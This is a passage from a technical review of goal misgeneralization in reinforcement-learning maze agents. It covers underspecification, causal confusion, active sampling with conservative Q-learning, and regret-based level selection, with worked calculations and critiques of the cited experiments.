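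Anyone who searches 512 agents for oddities will find some that are due to chance. One agent slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, which the researchers consider almost certainly a statistical artefact. Chance is unlikely to explain the strong preferences, because each pair was tested on 1,000 levels and the standard error of a measured preference is therefore at most 1.6 percentage points.

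Experimenters who train only a few agents will usually miss such cases. If one seed in 500 produces a behaviour, ten training runs have a 2 per cent chance of including it. A 95 per cent chance requires about 1,500 runs.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the general term "underspecification" for this situation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. These models may behave very differently on other kinds of data. The paper demonstrates this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health-record analysis by changing arbitrary details, such as the seed, and then running stress tests, which probe a model with specially designed inputs. The test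 with the gem and the line is a stress test in this sense.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which the shortcut predicts better in training than the intended rule. Their example is a program that diagnoses skin cancer partly from the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks carry information that the image of the skin may lack, so the best-scoring program has to use them. Retrained models should all show the same defect if the failure is structural, but they can differ if the problem is underspecification.

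Agents trained with different seeds need not differ, though. The corner maze was underspecified too, and Langosco and colleagues got consistent results there with ten seeds. When the training data fit more than one rule, the network, the form of the input and the seed together determine which one an agent learns. If the network and the form of the input favour one rule strongly enough, the seed hardly matters.

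In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues found a strong bias towards colour in image classification. They trained networks to sort simple figures into three classes. Colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so any one of them was enough to identify the class. They then tested the networks on crossed figures, such as one with the colour of the first class and the shape of the second. Three very different kinds of network all relied mainly on colour, and the order of preference stayed the same over ten initializations. Solutions based on the preferred features also took up far more of the space of possible weights. This is evidence, at least in classifiers, that a search finds simple rules more easily.

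The seed may have mattered much more in the maze partly because the mouse had to find only one kind of object and could use either of two grids to do it. The classifiers had to tell three colours apart, which is impossible with one grid in which every figure is either bright or dark. The preference for colour is also not universal. Brown and Young later found that shape mattered more than colour in their mazes, using one seed per agent.

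### Which objects would settle the question

In all these experiments, the agents trained with a single object in the maze. To teach them which feature counts, a designer would have to add distinguishing levels for appearance, which contain a goal and a decoy that share only some features. The decoy should end the episode without reward. Otherwise the agent can touch it and carry on to the goal, which in a small maze reduces the return by less than 1 per cent at the usual discount.

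The pairs depend on what the designer wants:

| Intended rule | Goals and decoys needed in training |
|---|---|
| Go to the line, whatever its colour | red line with yellow gem, and yellow line with red gem; the same exchange with green and with blue |
| Go to the yellow object, whatever its shape | yellow gem with a red, green or white line; yellow line with a red, green or white gem |
| Go only to yellow lines | yellow line with a yellow gem; yellow line with a red, green or white line |

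A red line next to a yellow gem is not enough to teach the first rule, because an agent could learn to prefer red. Adding a yellow line next to a red gem rules that out. For the second rule, a network that uses only the red or only the green grid fails when the decoy is the same colour as its grid. White is included because it is bright in both grids.

A designer who thinks of the goal as "yellow" would probably not think of white decoys. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, recommend more varied training data, but say the main difficulty is knowing beforehand which kinds of variety will matter. When the relevant feature is known, this can take little effort. They trained a CoinRun agent with coins spread over the last 20 per cent of the level, and it then collected coins anywhere. So widening the goal region can work well in CoinRun, although it worked poorly in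 the maze.

### Was the mouse wrong?

The original reward function still applies when the cheese is moved out of the corner. In the test with the gem and the line, it does not determine which object to reward, because neither is the yellow line. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization partly by low reward in the new environment, so someone must first decide which object earns the reward. They therefore call choosing the gem a mistake only if the agent was meant to collect lines. Shah and colleagues define the intended goal as whatever the scoring function rewards, so their definition requires the same decision.

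Their definition also requires that the agent could pursue the intended goal in the new situation, if necessary after a little more training. A network that cannot detect a red line may not meet this condition. If it does not, its move to the gem is a failure of vision, and it would be misleading to call it a wrong goal.

A single choice between the two objects is not enough to call the mouse's behaviour an error, but the tests together make a much stronger case. According to the single-channel account, an agent that uses the green channel goes to the yellow gem rather than the red line, which is wrong if the designer meant lines. It also goes to the green line rather than the yellow gem, which is wrong if the designer meant yellow things. Either designer would find a fault in this agent that the training reward could not have revealed.

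## Uniform and active sampling of recorded episodes, 2023

Langosco and colleagues changed what their agents learned by changing the training levels. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) instead kept the training data fixed and changed how often the learner saw each part of it. Their learner trains only on recordings of another agent's episodes, about one in thirty of which comes from a maze with randomly placed cheese. Uniform sampling draws every part of the recordings with equal probability, while active sampling draws parts more often if they score high on a measure such as the model's error or uncertainty.

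### Causal confusion

Gupta and colleagues treat the corner shortcut as a case of causal confusion, in which a learner mistakes something that merely accompanies reward for its cause. The term comes from imitation learning, where a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on, which predicts the expert's braking well because the two almost always occur together in the recordings. But when the network drives the car, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so it never gets the signal to start braking. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to rely on pedestrians and other real reasons to brake, and it drives better.

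De Haan and colleagues produced the same failure in five control tasks by adding the previous action to the network's input. In Atari games such as Pong and Enduro, they printed the previous action on the screen as a small number. An expert's next action often resembles its last one, so the number is a good predictor of the next action. In Pong, the network given the number predicted unseen expert actions better than the network without it, but earned less reward when it played. The paper also cites driving results from another group, in which a network given the car's past path predicted the recordings better but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

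Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal reliance on the cue, because the cue still accompanies the right action in them. Similarly, testing in new mazes doesn't reveal the corner shortcut if the cheese is still in the corner.

To repair such a network, de Haan and colleagues train it to work with any subset of its inputs and then search for the right subset. They either let the network act with different subsets and compare the rewards, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. Both searches therefore require interaction with the environment or the expert, in addition to the recordings. The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) requires no interaction, but it relies on knowing in advance that the misleading cue is the previous action.

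Some researchers dispute the diagnosis. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that one group attributes these failures to covariate shift, in which the learner's own actions lead it into situations that are rare in the recordings. The corner maze is a simpler case because the experimenter moves the cheese regardless of the mouse's past actions.

Gupta and colleagues wanted a method that needs neither new interaction nor advance knowledge of the cue.

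### Conservative Q-learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded episodes. The recordings break down into transitions. Each consists of a situation s, the action a that the recorded agent took, the reward r that followed, and the next situation s′. From these, a network learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the return from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning moves this estimate towards the target

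y = r + γ max_b Q(s′, b),

which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action b. The difference between y and Q(s, a) is the temporal-difference error. An older copy of the network supplies the Q-values in the target, so that the target does not shift with every update.

The maximum ranges over all actions, including ones that nobody took in the recordings. If the network happens to overestimate one of these, the maximum tends to pick it, and the mistake spreads to earlier situations. An agent that can act will eventually try the action and find out what it is worth, but an offline learner cannot. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a penalty. The version that Gupta and colleagues use minimizes

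½ E[(Q(s, a) − y)²] + λ E[log Σ_b exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)],

where E is the average over transitions drawn from the recordings, a is the recorded action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The first term is ordinary Q-learning. The second is large when some other action has a higher value than the recorded one. For example, if there are four possible moves and the network gives the recorded move a value of 5 and each of the others a value of 2, the expression in the second pair of brackets is about 0.14. If the value of one unrecorded move rises to 8, the expression rises to about 3.05, and training lowers the value of that move and raises the value of the recorded one. Kumar and colleagues prove that a strong enough penalty of this kind keeps the estimated value of a policy from exceeding its true value.

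Gupta and colleagues chose this algorithm because it works well on narrow, biased recordings, which are the most likely to cause causal confusion. The penalty alone does not prevent the agent from learning the corner shortcut, because the recorded moves lead to the corner in 97 per cent of the episodes and so fit both rules.

The remaining episodes are more useful here than they would be to an agent learning by trial and error, which doesn't see a better route when it fails. A successful recording contains the route to the cheese, and both terms of the objective raise the value of the moves along it. But these moves make up a very small part of the average E. Active sampling changes the probabilities used in that average without changing the formula.

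### Scoring the transitions

The method starts with an ensemble of Q-networks, five in the maze, that differ in their random initial weights. Each has its own target, but all train on the same transitions. When the networks estimate different values for an action, Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that the data do not yet determine its value.

Raw Q-values are a poor way to measure disagreement, because two networks can rank the moves identically while one gives higher values throughout. Gupta and colleagues therefore compute the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than the average action in the same situation:

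A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b w(b) Q(s, b), with w(b) = exp Q(s, b) / Σ_c exp Q(s, c).

The weights w(b) give most of the influence to the actions with the highest values.

At a fork with the cheese to the left and the corner to the right, one network might value left at 6 and right at 4, a second might give 16 and 14, and a third 4 and 6. The advantage of left is 0.24 in the first two networks, which both rate left higher, and −1.76 in the third. The variance of the three advantages is about 0.9, which reflects a real disagreement about where to go. The variance of the raw values for left is about 28, mostly because the second network's values are 10 higher than the first's, a difference that doesn't affect which direction is rated higher.

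Gupta and colleagues use this variance as the transition's score. They compute it for the recorded action in the variant *Variance-data* and for the action the networks rate highest in *Variance-greedy*.

The third variant, *TD-Error*, uses the size of the temporal-difference error. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) proposed this score for agents that store their own recent experience and learn from it repeatedly, on the reasoning that a large error marks a surprising transition, from which there is more to learn. In the maze, the error and the variance should be large at different moments. If a network predicts reward only in the corner, its error is large at the step where the mouse reaches cheese somewhere else. The variance can already be large at the fork if the networks' predictions differ there.

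The program divides each score by the sum of all the scores to get probabilities. It then draws a batch of 2,048 transitions with these probabilities and updates the networks on them. In the maze, it rescores the whole data set after every eight updates. The first epoch, or pass through the data, uses uniform sampling because disagreement among untrained networks depends more on their random weights than on the recordings.

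### What the scores do to a batch

The effect on a batch is easy to calculate for the maze data if all episodes have the same length. Let the transitions from the 200 random-goal episodes score k times as much, on average, as those from the 6,000 corner episodes. Their share of a batch is then

200k / (200k + 6,000) = k / (k + 30).

| Average score of a random-goal transition, relative to the others (k) | Share of the batch | Transitions out of 2,048 |
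|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same as uniform sampling) | 3.2% | 66 |
| 5 | 14.3% | 293 |
| 10 | 25% | 512 |
| 30 | 50% | 1,024 |
| 100 | 76.9% | 1,575 |

These values of k are illustrative. Gupta and colleagues don't report the ratio for the maze, and it changes during training. As the networks learn the random-goal episodes, their errors and disagreements on them should shrink, so k falls towards 1 and active sampling becomes more like uniform sampling.

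For a single update, k = 10 works much like a data set with a random-goal share of α = 0.25. But training repeats the same 200 mazes, so the network may memorize them instead of learning to look for the cheese. A data set in which a quarter of the goals were random would be safer.

The calculation also assumes that the learner gives every drawn transition equal weight. Prioritized replay normally corrects for uneven sampling. Schaul and colleagues multiply each update by a weight that, at full strength, is proportional to 1/P(i), where P(i) is the probability of drawing transition i. A transition ten times as likely to be drawn then counts for a tenth as much, and the average update is the same as under uniform sampling. The correction is useful if the aim is to learn faster without changing the solution, but here the aim is to change the balance. Gupta and colleagues found that training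 worked better with the correction switched off. Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores*, reached the same conclusion with a different score, finding that training under full correction matched uniform sampling.

### The maze test

Gupta and colleagues recorded their episodes with a PPO agent from the work of Langosco and colleagues. The agent controls a mouse that starts at the bottom left and earns 10 points for reaching the cheese. The cheese was at the top right in 6,000 episodes and at a random place in 200. The agent had presumably trained with cheese in random places, since a corner-seeking agent would have left few recordings of the mouse reaching cheese elsewhere.

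The main text's figure caption gives 6,000 corner episodes and 200 random-goal episodes, which fits the text's description of the data as mostly corner episodes. In the appendix, Gupta and colleagues reverse these counts, probably by mistake. With 6,000 random-goal episodes, uniform sampling would have been unlikely to produce a preference for the corner, and there would have been no rare exceptions for active sampling to find.

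The agents were tested separately in mazes with corner cheese and mazes with random cheese, using nine random seeds. With corner cheese, uniform and active sampling did about equally well. With random cheese, active sampling matched uniform sampling's best score in half as many training steps, but both ended at similar scores. According to the figure caption, active sampling earned a higher reward on random goals, while the main text describes the gain as mostly faster learning. Both descriptions can be true of different stages of training.

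Even the lower-scoring uniform-sampling agents could navigate to the top right corner of hard mazes. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these agents failed only to identify where the goal was.

The rare episodes were enough to teach the intended rule to some extent under both kinds of sampling, and active sampling mainly changed how soon that happened. This agrees with the CoinRun experiment, in which randomly placed coins in just 2 per cent of levels made a large difference. It also makes early stopping much more important than if the two methods had ended with different rules.

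### Why an ordinary test would end training too soon

Practitioners usually draw the test set from the same distribution as the training data and stop training when the test score stops improving. In this experiment, the score in the corner mazes levelled off between 10,000 and 20,000 updates. Gupta and colleagues point out that these mazes would make up 97 per cent of an ordinary test set, so the overall score would have levelled off then too.

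A test set with the training proportions would show little of the later progress. Suppose an agent already reaches the cheese in every corner maze, and further training raises its success with random cheese from 25 to 75 per cent. Its score on this test set rises only from 97.6 to 99.2 per cent. With 100 test mazes, that improvement is about the same size as the standard error of the first score, which is about 1.5 percentage points. Someone watching this score would reasonably stop training and keep an agent that fails in three out of four mazes with random cheese.

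According to Gupta and colleagues, an agent trained with active sampling would at that point have been much better at finding randomly placed cheese and about as good in the other mazes. Active sampling can therefore have a large practical advantage even if uniform sampling would eventually perform as well.

The experimenters had to build a separate test for random goals to see this advantage, which required knowing that the shortcut was a position. Computing the scores doesn't require this knowledge, so a designer who doesn't know the shortcut can still use active sampling, but may have trouble telling whether it has worked or when to stop. Gupta and colleagues also chose their stopping points by running the agents in the environment after every epoch, which is impossible when only recordings are available.

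### A warning light in traffic

The Traffic-World experiment resembles the brake-light example. A car drives along a small grid behind other vehicles and has to pass a traffic light. A tile in the top left corner of the image turns yellow whenever the vehicle in front is stopped or blocked. A driver that stopped only when the tile was yellow would take the best action in 98 per cent of the recorded data. The tile doesn't help when the car is first in the queue at a red light, and it is misleading when it turns yellow although the road is clear.

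Gupta and colleagues trained agents on 7,000 episodes and averaged the reward over four test situations, three of them rare in the recordings. They also trained agents on images without the tile, a comparison missing from the maze experiment. With uniform sampling, the tile quadrupled the number of updates needed to reach the same solution. With active sampling, agents that saw the tile did about as well as agents trained with uniform sampling that didn't see it. Agents trained with either of the two variance scores found a good solution quickly. Results with the error score differed a lot among the seven seeds, though some runs succeeded very early.

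This experiment also provides the most direct evidence that the scores are high for the right data. After one epoch of uniform sampling, the team examined transitions in which the tile flashed but the recorded driver moved ahead because there was room. These are the cases in which following the tile is a mistake. Their *Variance-data* scores lay in the 98th percentile of all transitions, although nothing in the scoring identifies the tile as a cue.

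### The previous action in Enduro

For a larger test, Gupta and colleagues used Atari recordings and printed the previous action on the images, as de Haan and colleagues had done. Only a few of the 20 games they tried showed causal confusion, so a cue that predicts well does not always do harm. They chose Enduro, a car-racing game in which the printed action consistently slowed learning and lowered the final reward, which makes it a sensible place to test a remedy.

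All the active-sampling variants learned faster here than uniform sampling, and their highest reward was about 40 per cent greater. In the maze, the final scores were similar.

The team then discarded part of the recordings at random and trained on the rest. Gupta and colleagues report these rewards:

| Share of the data kept | Uniform | Variance-data | Variance-greedy | TD-Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
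| 50% | 470 | 780 | 560 | 560 |
| 70% | 570 | 850 | 810 | 820 |
| 90% | 660 | 1,000 | 890 | 980 |

With 70 per cent of the data, every active variant beat uniform sampling with 90 per cent. *Variance-data* did so even with half the data. Gupta and colleagues write that the active variants with 70 per cent also beat uniform sampling on the full data set, which is plausible. They infer that simply collecting more data with the same skew is unlikely to resolve causal confusion, but this goes a little too far. Uniform sampling's reward rose from 470 to 660 as the data grew, so more data did help, though it was a much less efficient way to raise reward than active sampling.

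It is also unclear how much of the gain in Enduro comes from reducing causal confusion. Schaul and colleagues found that prioritized replay beat uniform replay in 41 of 49 Atari games with no action printed on the images. Active sampling may therefore improve play in Enduro for other reasons, such as concentrating on difficult stretches of road. Gupta and colleagues trained a uniform-sampling agent on clean images for comparison. An active-sampling agent trained on clean images would show how much of the 40 per cent gain is a general benefit. This objection applies less to the maze result, because the agents there differed on random goals but not on corner goals.

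Another experiment tested whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better sampling. A larger ensemble usually measures disagreement more reliably, but it may also play better. To separate the two effects, the team trained ensembles of three and ten networks on identical batches, selected using either the small ensemble's scores or the large one's. Both ensembles learned faster on batches selected with the large ensemble's scores, though the small one still ended with a lower reward than the large one on these batches. Better estimates therefore helped to select more useful transitions. The difference shrank when both ensembles began with a longer period of uniform sampling, presumably because three networks then gave reasonable estimates too.

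### Noise and shared mistakes

A well-known weakness of scores based on error is that the error stays large when the reward is partly random, however much the agent learns. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with five options whose rewards have the same average but different amounts of noise. Sampling by error kept returning to the noisiest option and neglected the steadiest, and in a grid with noisy rewards near the start and a large, reliable reward at the end, it replayed the noisy squares too often.

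The corner maze has no noise in its rewards or transitions, and Gupta and colleagues leave noisy environments to future work. In a realistic data set, active sampling could give a random fluctuation the same priority as a rare episode that distinguishes the intended rule from the shortcut. As a remedy, *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (2024) proposes scoring each transition by an estimate of its expected error instead of a single noisy measurement.

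Disagreement within an ensemble is less sensitive to noise, but if all the networks make the same mistake, the variance is zero and the method misses it. This could well happen with the corner shortcut, which agents learned regardless of seed. An ensemble would probably be better at exposing the choice between colours, because agents trained with different seeds had different preferences. In the maze data, the 200 random-goal episodes evidently kept the networks from agreeing completely, but 20 might not have been enough.

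Carrasco-Davis and colleagues combine the two kinds of score to avoid both failures. Let D be the variance within the ensemble plus the squared distance between the ensemble's average prediction and the target, and let N be the estimated noise. Their score is

½ log(1 + D/N).

The sampling score stays high when the networks agree on a wrong answer, because their average is then far from the target, and it falls when the noise is large. On 57 Atari games, agents that sampled by this score had a higher median game score than agents that sampled by error, including an otherwise identical ensemble. The games had no deliberately added shortcut, so the result supports the sampling score as a way to learn efficiently, and only indirectly as a remedy for causal confusion.

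### Instability and computing time

Active sampling can also destabilise Q-learning. The value of one move depends on the values of the moves after it, so repeated updates to a single transition can badly distort neighbouring values. In Traffic-World and the maze, where episodes last about 20 to 30 steps and rewards are rare, Gupta and colleagues sometimes saw Q-values explode under *TD-Error* and *Variance-data*. Limiting the size of the updates partly helped. Scoring whole episodes, for example by their highest-scoring transition, made training much steadier but added more settings to choose.

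Halving the number of updates does not halve the computation, because the program repeatedly scores the whole data set. At 20 to 30 steps per episode, the 6,200 maze recordings contain 124,000 to 186,000 transitions. The networks process all of them for scoring after every eight updates, which together use 16,384 transitions, so scoring covers roughly eight to eleven times as many transitions as training. Scoring takes less computation per transition because it does not change the weights, and the variance-based agents still reached uniform sampling's best maze score in less wall-clock time. The error score takes twice as long to compute as the variance because it also requires values for the next situation.

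In Enduro, Gupta and colleagues tried a version that needs less computation because it updates only the scores of transitions in the current batch, as prioritized replay does. The final reward was slightly lower, and the agents needed twice as many updates to reach it because many scores were out of date.

The ensemble need not add much computing time. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues used ten networks that shared all but their last layers. Each iteration took 20.7 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 18.5 seconds for a single network. The difference was much larger on an ordinary processor, where the ensemble took 28.4 seconds and the single network took 17.8.

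### A later test on a robot arm

Saxena and Scheinker later ran a closely related test of error-based sampling on fixed recordings. A simulated three-joint arm has to push a disk to a goal. In 950 recorded episodes the way is clear, and in 35 an obstacle stands between the disk and the goal, so the arm has to push the disk around it. Pushing straight towards the goal therefore works in 96 per cent of the episodes. They present this as a problem of rare data and don't discuss shortcuts, but the structure is similar to that of the maze recordings.

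They compared several sampling rules over 20 seeds. All of them succeeded in nearly every task with a clear path. The tasks with an obstacle separated them:

| Sampling rule | Success with an obstacle | Share of the batch from obstacle episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.49 | 6.9% |
| By temporal-difference error | 0.51 | 8.4% |
| By how unusual a stretch of movement is relative to its goal | 0.69 | 22% |
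| Half from each kind of episode, using labels | 0.74 | 50% |

Sampling by error barely helped, probably because a transition from an obstacle episode was only about 1.2 times as likely to enter a batch as any other transition (last column). In the maze calculation, the same ratio would raise the share of random-goal transitions from 3.2 to about 4 per cent.

The more successful rule selects recordings by how unusual they are, rather than by error or uncertainty. It cuts them into stretches of 24 steps, describes each stretch by the goal's position and by the direction and distance from the disk to the goal, and draws half of each batch from the most unusual tenth. When Saxena and Scheinker scored single transitions by how unusual they were, success was close to or below that of uniform sampling, because an obstacle episode looks ordinary at any one moment. Such an episode is rare because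 of how the disk moves relative to its goal, and the same applies to an episode in which a mouse turns away from the corner.

This is evidence against relying on error scores in general, but it doesn't contradict the maze result. The arm learns with a different algorithm, and Saxena and Scheinker did not test ensemble variance, the more dependable score in Traffic-World. Their experiment does include a useful baseline that the maze experiment lacks, a rule that uses knowledge of which episodes are rare. In the maze, a designer who knows which 200 recordings have random goals can draw half of every batch from them. Comparing active sampling with this rule would show how much of the possible benefit the scores provide.

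### Recordings without exceptions

No sampling method can help if none of the recordings comes from a level that distinguishes the shortcut from the intended goal, because both then fit every transition equally well. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a similar case in robot control, where part of a network can reproduce a term of the desired output exactly by copying its input. This shortcut solves the imitation problem exactly, so more data of the same kind cannot remove it.

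*Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) creates the missing cases artificially. It identifies objects that the agent's action does not affect and replaces their states with states from other recordings, which breaks accidental connections between those objects and the action. In the corner maze, a designer who moved the cheese like this would also have to recompute the rewards, because a recorded walk to the corner gets no reward once the cheese is elsewhere. A designer with access to the maze generator can instead produce new levels and select whole levels for training by their regret.

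## Choosing training mazes by regret, 2025

When the cheese is away from the corner in only a few training mazes, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses little reward on average but fails badly in those few. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed concentrating training on such failures. A second process searches for mazes in which the mouse gets much less reward than it could, and the mouse then trains mainly on those. Unsupervised environment design already worked this way, but researchers had used it to speed up learning and prepare agents for difficult levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied whether it also prevents goal misgeneralization, first with two theorems and then with agents in three kinds of maze.

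### Levels in training and deployment

The theorems compare two goals in the same level. Let V(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ when the intended goal brings the reward. Let W(π; θ) be its expected return if the shortcut's goal, such as reaching the corner, brought the reward instead. Training uses only V. In this notation, the regret of a policy is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

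where the maximum is over all policies π′.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximizes W also maximizes V, and C-distinguishing if at least one policy that maximizes W falls more than C short of the maximum of V. When C = 0, every level is exactly one of the two. When C is larger, a level where the shortcut adds only a short detour may be neither. A single policy that falls short is enough to make a level C-distinguishing, so training on that level doesn't penalize every shortcut.

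A share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the C-distinguishing share is β, which is larger than α. The dangerous case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

### Why a high average return permits the shortcut

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a policy is acceptable if its average return is within ε of the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one acceptable policy pursues the shortcut's goal perfectly in deployment and loses more than βC of the intended return there.

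They prove this by constructing the policy. In every C-distinguishing level, it maximizes W in a way that loses more than C. In every other level, it maximizes W in any way, which is also optimal for the intended goal if the level is non-distinguishing. In training, the policy therefore loses at most 1 in a share α of the levels, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.9, a policy could pass training with an average loss of at most 0.01 and then lose more than 0.9 in deployment.

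The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training is likely to find one. Mice that go to the cheese everywhere are also within the tolerance, and which policy training finds depends on the network and the learning algorithm, which the theorem does not cover. Raising α above ε does not guarantee the intended rule either. It excludes a mouse that earns nothing in any distinguishing level, but a mouse that picks up cheese near its route and ignores the rest may still be within the tolerance.

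### Why low worst-case regret rules it out

The alternative objective is minimax expected regret:

minimize over π the maximum over Λ of G(π; Λ).

Here Λ can be any distribution over the available levels, and G(π; Λ) is the policy's average regret on it. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the worst Λ for it contains only mazes where the cheese is somewhere else, even if the generator rarely produces them.

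Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of this minimum loses at most ε on average in deployment, whatever α and β are. The minimum is zero because a policy that sees the whole level can act optimally in every level. A policy within ε of it therefore has a worst-case regret of at most ε, and its regret in deployment can't be higher because the deployment distribution is one of the possible Λ. If the search for bad levels is imperfect but always finds a distribution whose regret is within η of the worst, the loss is at most ε + η.

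Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best return on every possible distribution is always within ε of minimax regret. A designer who wants protection against every change of distribution therefore has to reach this objective, whatever training method they use.

But the same ε is a much stricter requirement here than in the theorem about average return. Average regret over a set of levels can't exceed the regret in the worst one, so worst-case regret is the regret in the worst level. A mouse that seeks the cheese but always gets lost in one maze out of a million has a worst-case regret of about 1, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. It seems unlikely that any trained network has a small regret in every maze that fits on the grid. The theorem is a good reason to aim at minimax regret, but experiments are needed to show whether doing so helps a trained mouse.

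The guarantee is also weaker if the agent sees only part of the level. If two mazes look the same from the starting position, but the cheese is on the left in one and on the right in the other, no policy can be optimal in both, so some regret is unavoidable. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that once the agent reaches its regret bound, the selection process keeps choosing levels in which regret can't fall further. The mice in the 2025 experiments see the whole maze, so they avoid this problem.

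### Three ways to choose levels

Domain randomization is the baseline. In each cycle, the program generates 256 new levels. Each level comes from a generator of mostly distinguishing levels with probability α, and otherwise from a generator of non-distinguishing levels. The mouse plays 128 steps in each level, and then PPO updates its network.

Robust prioritized level replay comes from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021). It keeps a store of levels, 4,096 in these experiments, and runs two kinds of cycle:

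1. In about two cycles out of three, the program generates new levels from the same mixture. The mouse plays them without learning from them, and the program estimates its regret in each. The levels with the highest estimates stay in the store.
2. In the remaining cycles, the program draws levels from the store, favouring high estimates. The mouse plays them, PPO updates its network, and the program revises the estimates.

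Jiang and colleagues use a bound to justify not training the agent on new levels. The bound applies once neither the agent nor the selection process can improve any further. If a share p of training comes from levels selected by regret and the rest from random ones, the agent's worst-case regret can exceed the minimum by up to 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and p = 1/3, this limit is 1.33, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1. If the agent learns only from selected levels, the excess is zero.

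The draw from the store depends on rank. In the usual formula, given for example by Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) in *PACE*, a level's weight is

(1/rank)^(1/τ).

Abdel Sadek and colleagues set the temperature τ to 0.1. At this temperature, the formula gives the top-ranked level 1,024 times the weight of the second-ranked level, so a few distinguishing levels at the top of the ranking can strongly affect training. A separate term gives some weight to levels the mouse has not played for a long time.

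ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), adds a third step. After each update, the program makes altered copies of the levels the mouse has just played, estimates the mouse's regret in each copy, and stores the copies with high estimates. The method assumes that a small edit changes regret only a little, so altered copies of a high-regret level are worth trying.

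In the main experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, each copy differs from the original level by twelve random edits. In the corner maze, an edit adds a wall, removes a wall or moves the mouse's starting position, but never moves the cheese. ACCEL can therefore multiply the distinguishing levels it has found, but it can't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

All the methods train the mouse for the same number of steps, but the two regret-based ones need extra play to score levels. In the corner and dish mazes, a regret-based run took about 80 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 40 for domain randomization.

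### Two estimates of regret

Calculating regret requires knowing the best achievable return, which is usually unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare an exact calculation with an estimate that could also be used in other environments.

The exact version, *oracle-latest*, computes the return for taking the shortest path to the cheese and subtracts the average return that the mouse has just earned in the level. If the cheese is 20 steps away and the mouse goes to the corner instead, the result is 0.98 − 0 = 0.98.

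The other version, *max-latest*, replaces the best achievable return with the highest return the mouse has earned in that level. If the mouse has never reached the cheese there, both terms are zero and so is the estimated regret. A single accidental success corrects this by raising the highest return to close to 1, where it stays for as long as the level remains in the store. The estimate then stays high until the mouse learns to reach the cheese reliably.

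### The three mazes

The mazes are 13×13 grids in which each square is a wall with probability 25 per cent. Unlike in Procgen mazes, there can be several routes between two squares, or none. An episode lasts at most 128 steps. The network receives a stack of grids of zeros and ones, with separate grids for the walls, the mouse and each kind of object.

In the corner maze, the non-distinguishing generator puts the cheese in the top left corner, and the other generator puts it on a random free square. α is the share of mazes with randomly placed cheese.

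In the dish maze, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and both change position from level to level. In the distinguishing levels, they lie on separate squares, and reaching either one ends the episode, but only the cheese brings reward. The network receives the cheese's position in one grid but the dish's in six identical grids. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added these copies to encourage the shortcut of going to the dish.

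The third maze is a version of the keys-and-chests game. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the mostly distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens. It can open at most three chests in either kind of level, so collecting more than three keys wastes time.

The team trained for 200 million steps in the first two mazes and 400 million in the third, with eight, three and five random seeds respectively. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and also tried 0 and 1. They tested on 256 new levels from the distinguishing generator.

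### How many exceptions each method needed

Domain randomization produced the shortcut in the corner maze until about 10 per cent of the training levels were distinguishing, whereas 2 per cent had been enough in CoinRun. Even at 1 per cent, where the method failed, the mouse evidently had plenty of opportunities to see cheese outside the corner. If each cycle adds 256 new levels, a run of 200 million steps includes about 1.56 million levels, of which about 15,600 come from the distinguishing generator at α = 0.01.

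All four combinations of a regret-based method and an estimate led agents to learn the intended rule in the corner maze at α = 0.01, and some still did at lower values of α.

| Maze | Share needed with domain randomization | Result with regret-based selection |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | about 10% | all versions succeed at 1%, some below it |
| Dish | about 1% | succeeds at lower shares |
| Keys and chests | about 10% | succeeds at lower shares, except ACCEL with *max-latest* |

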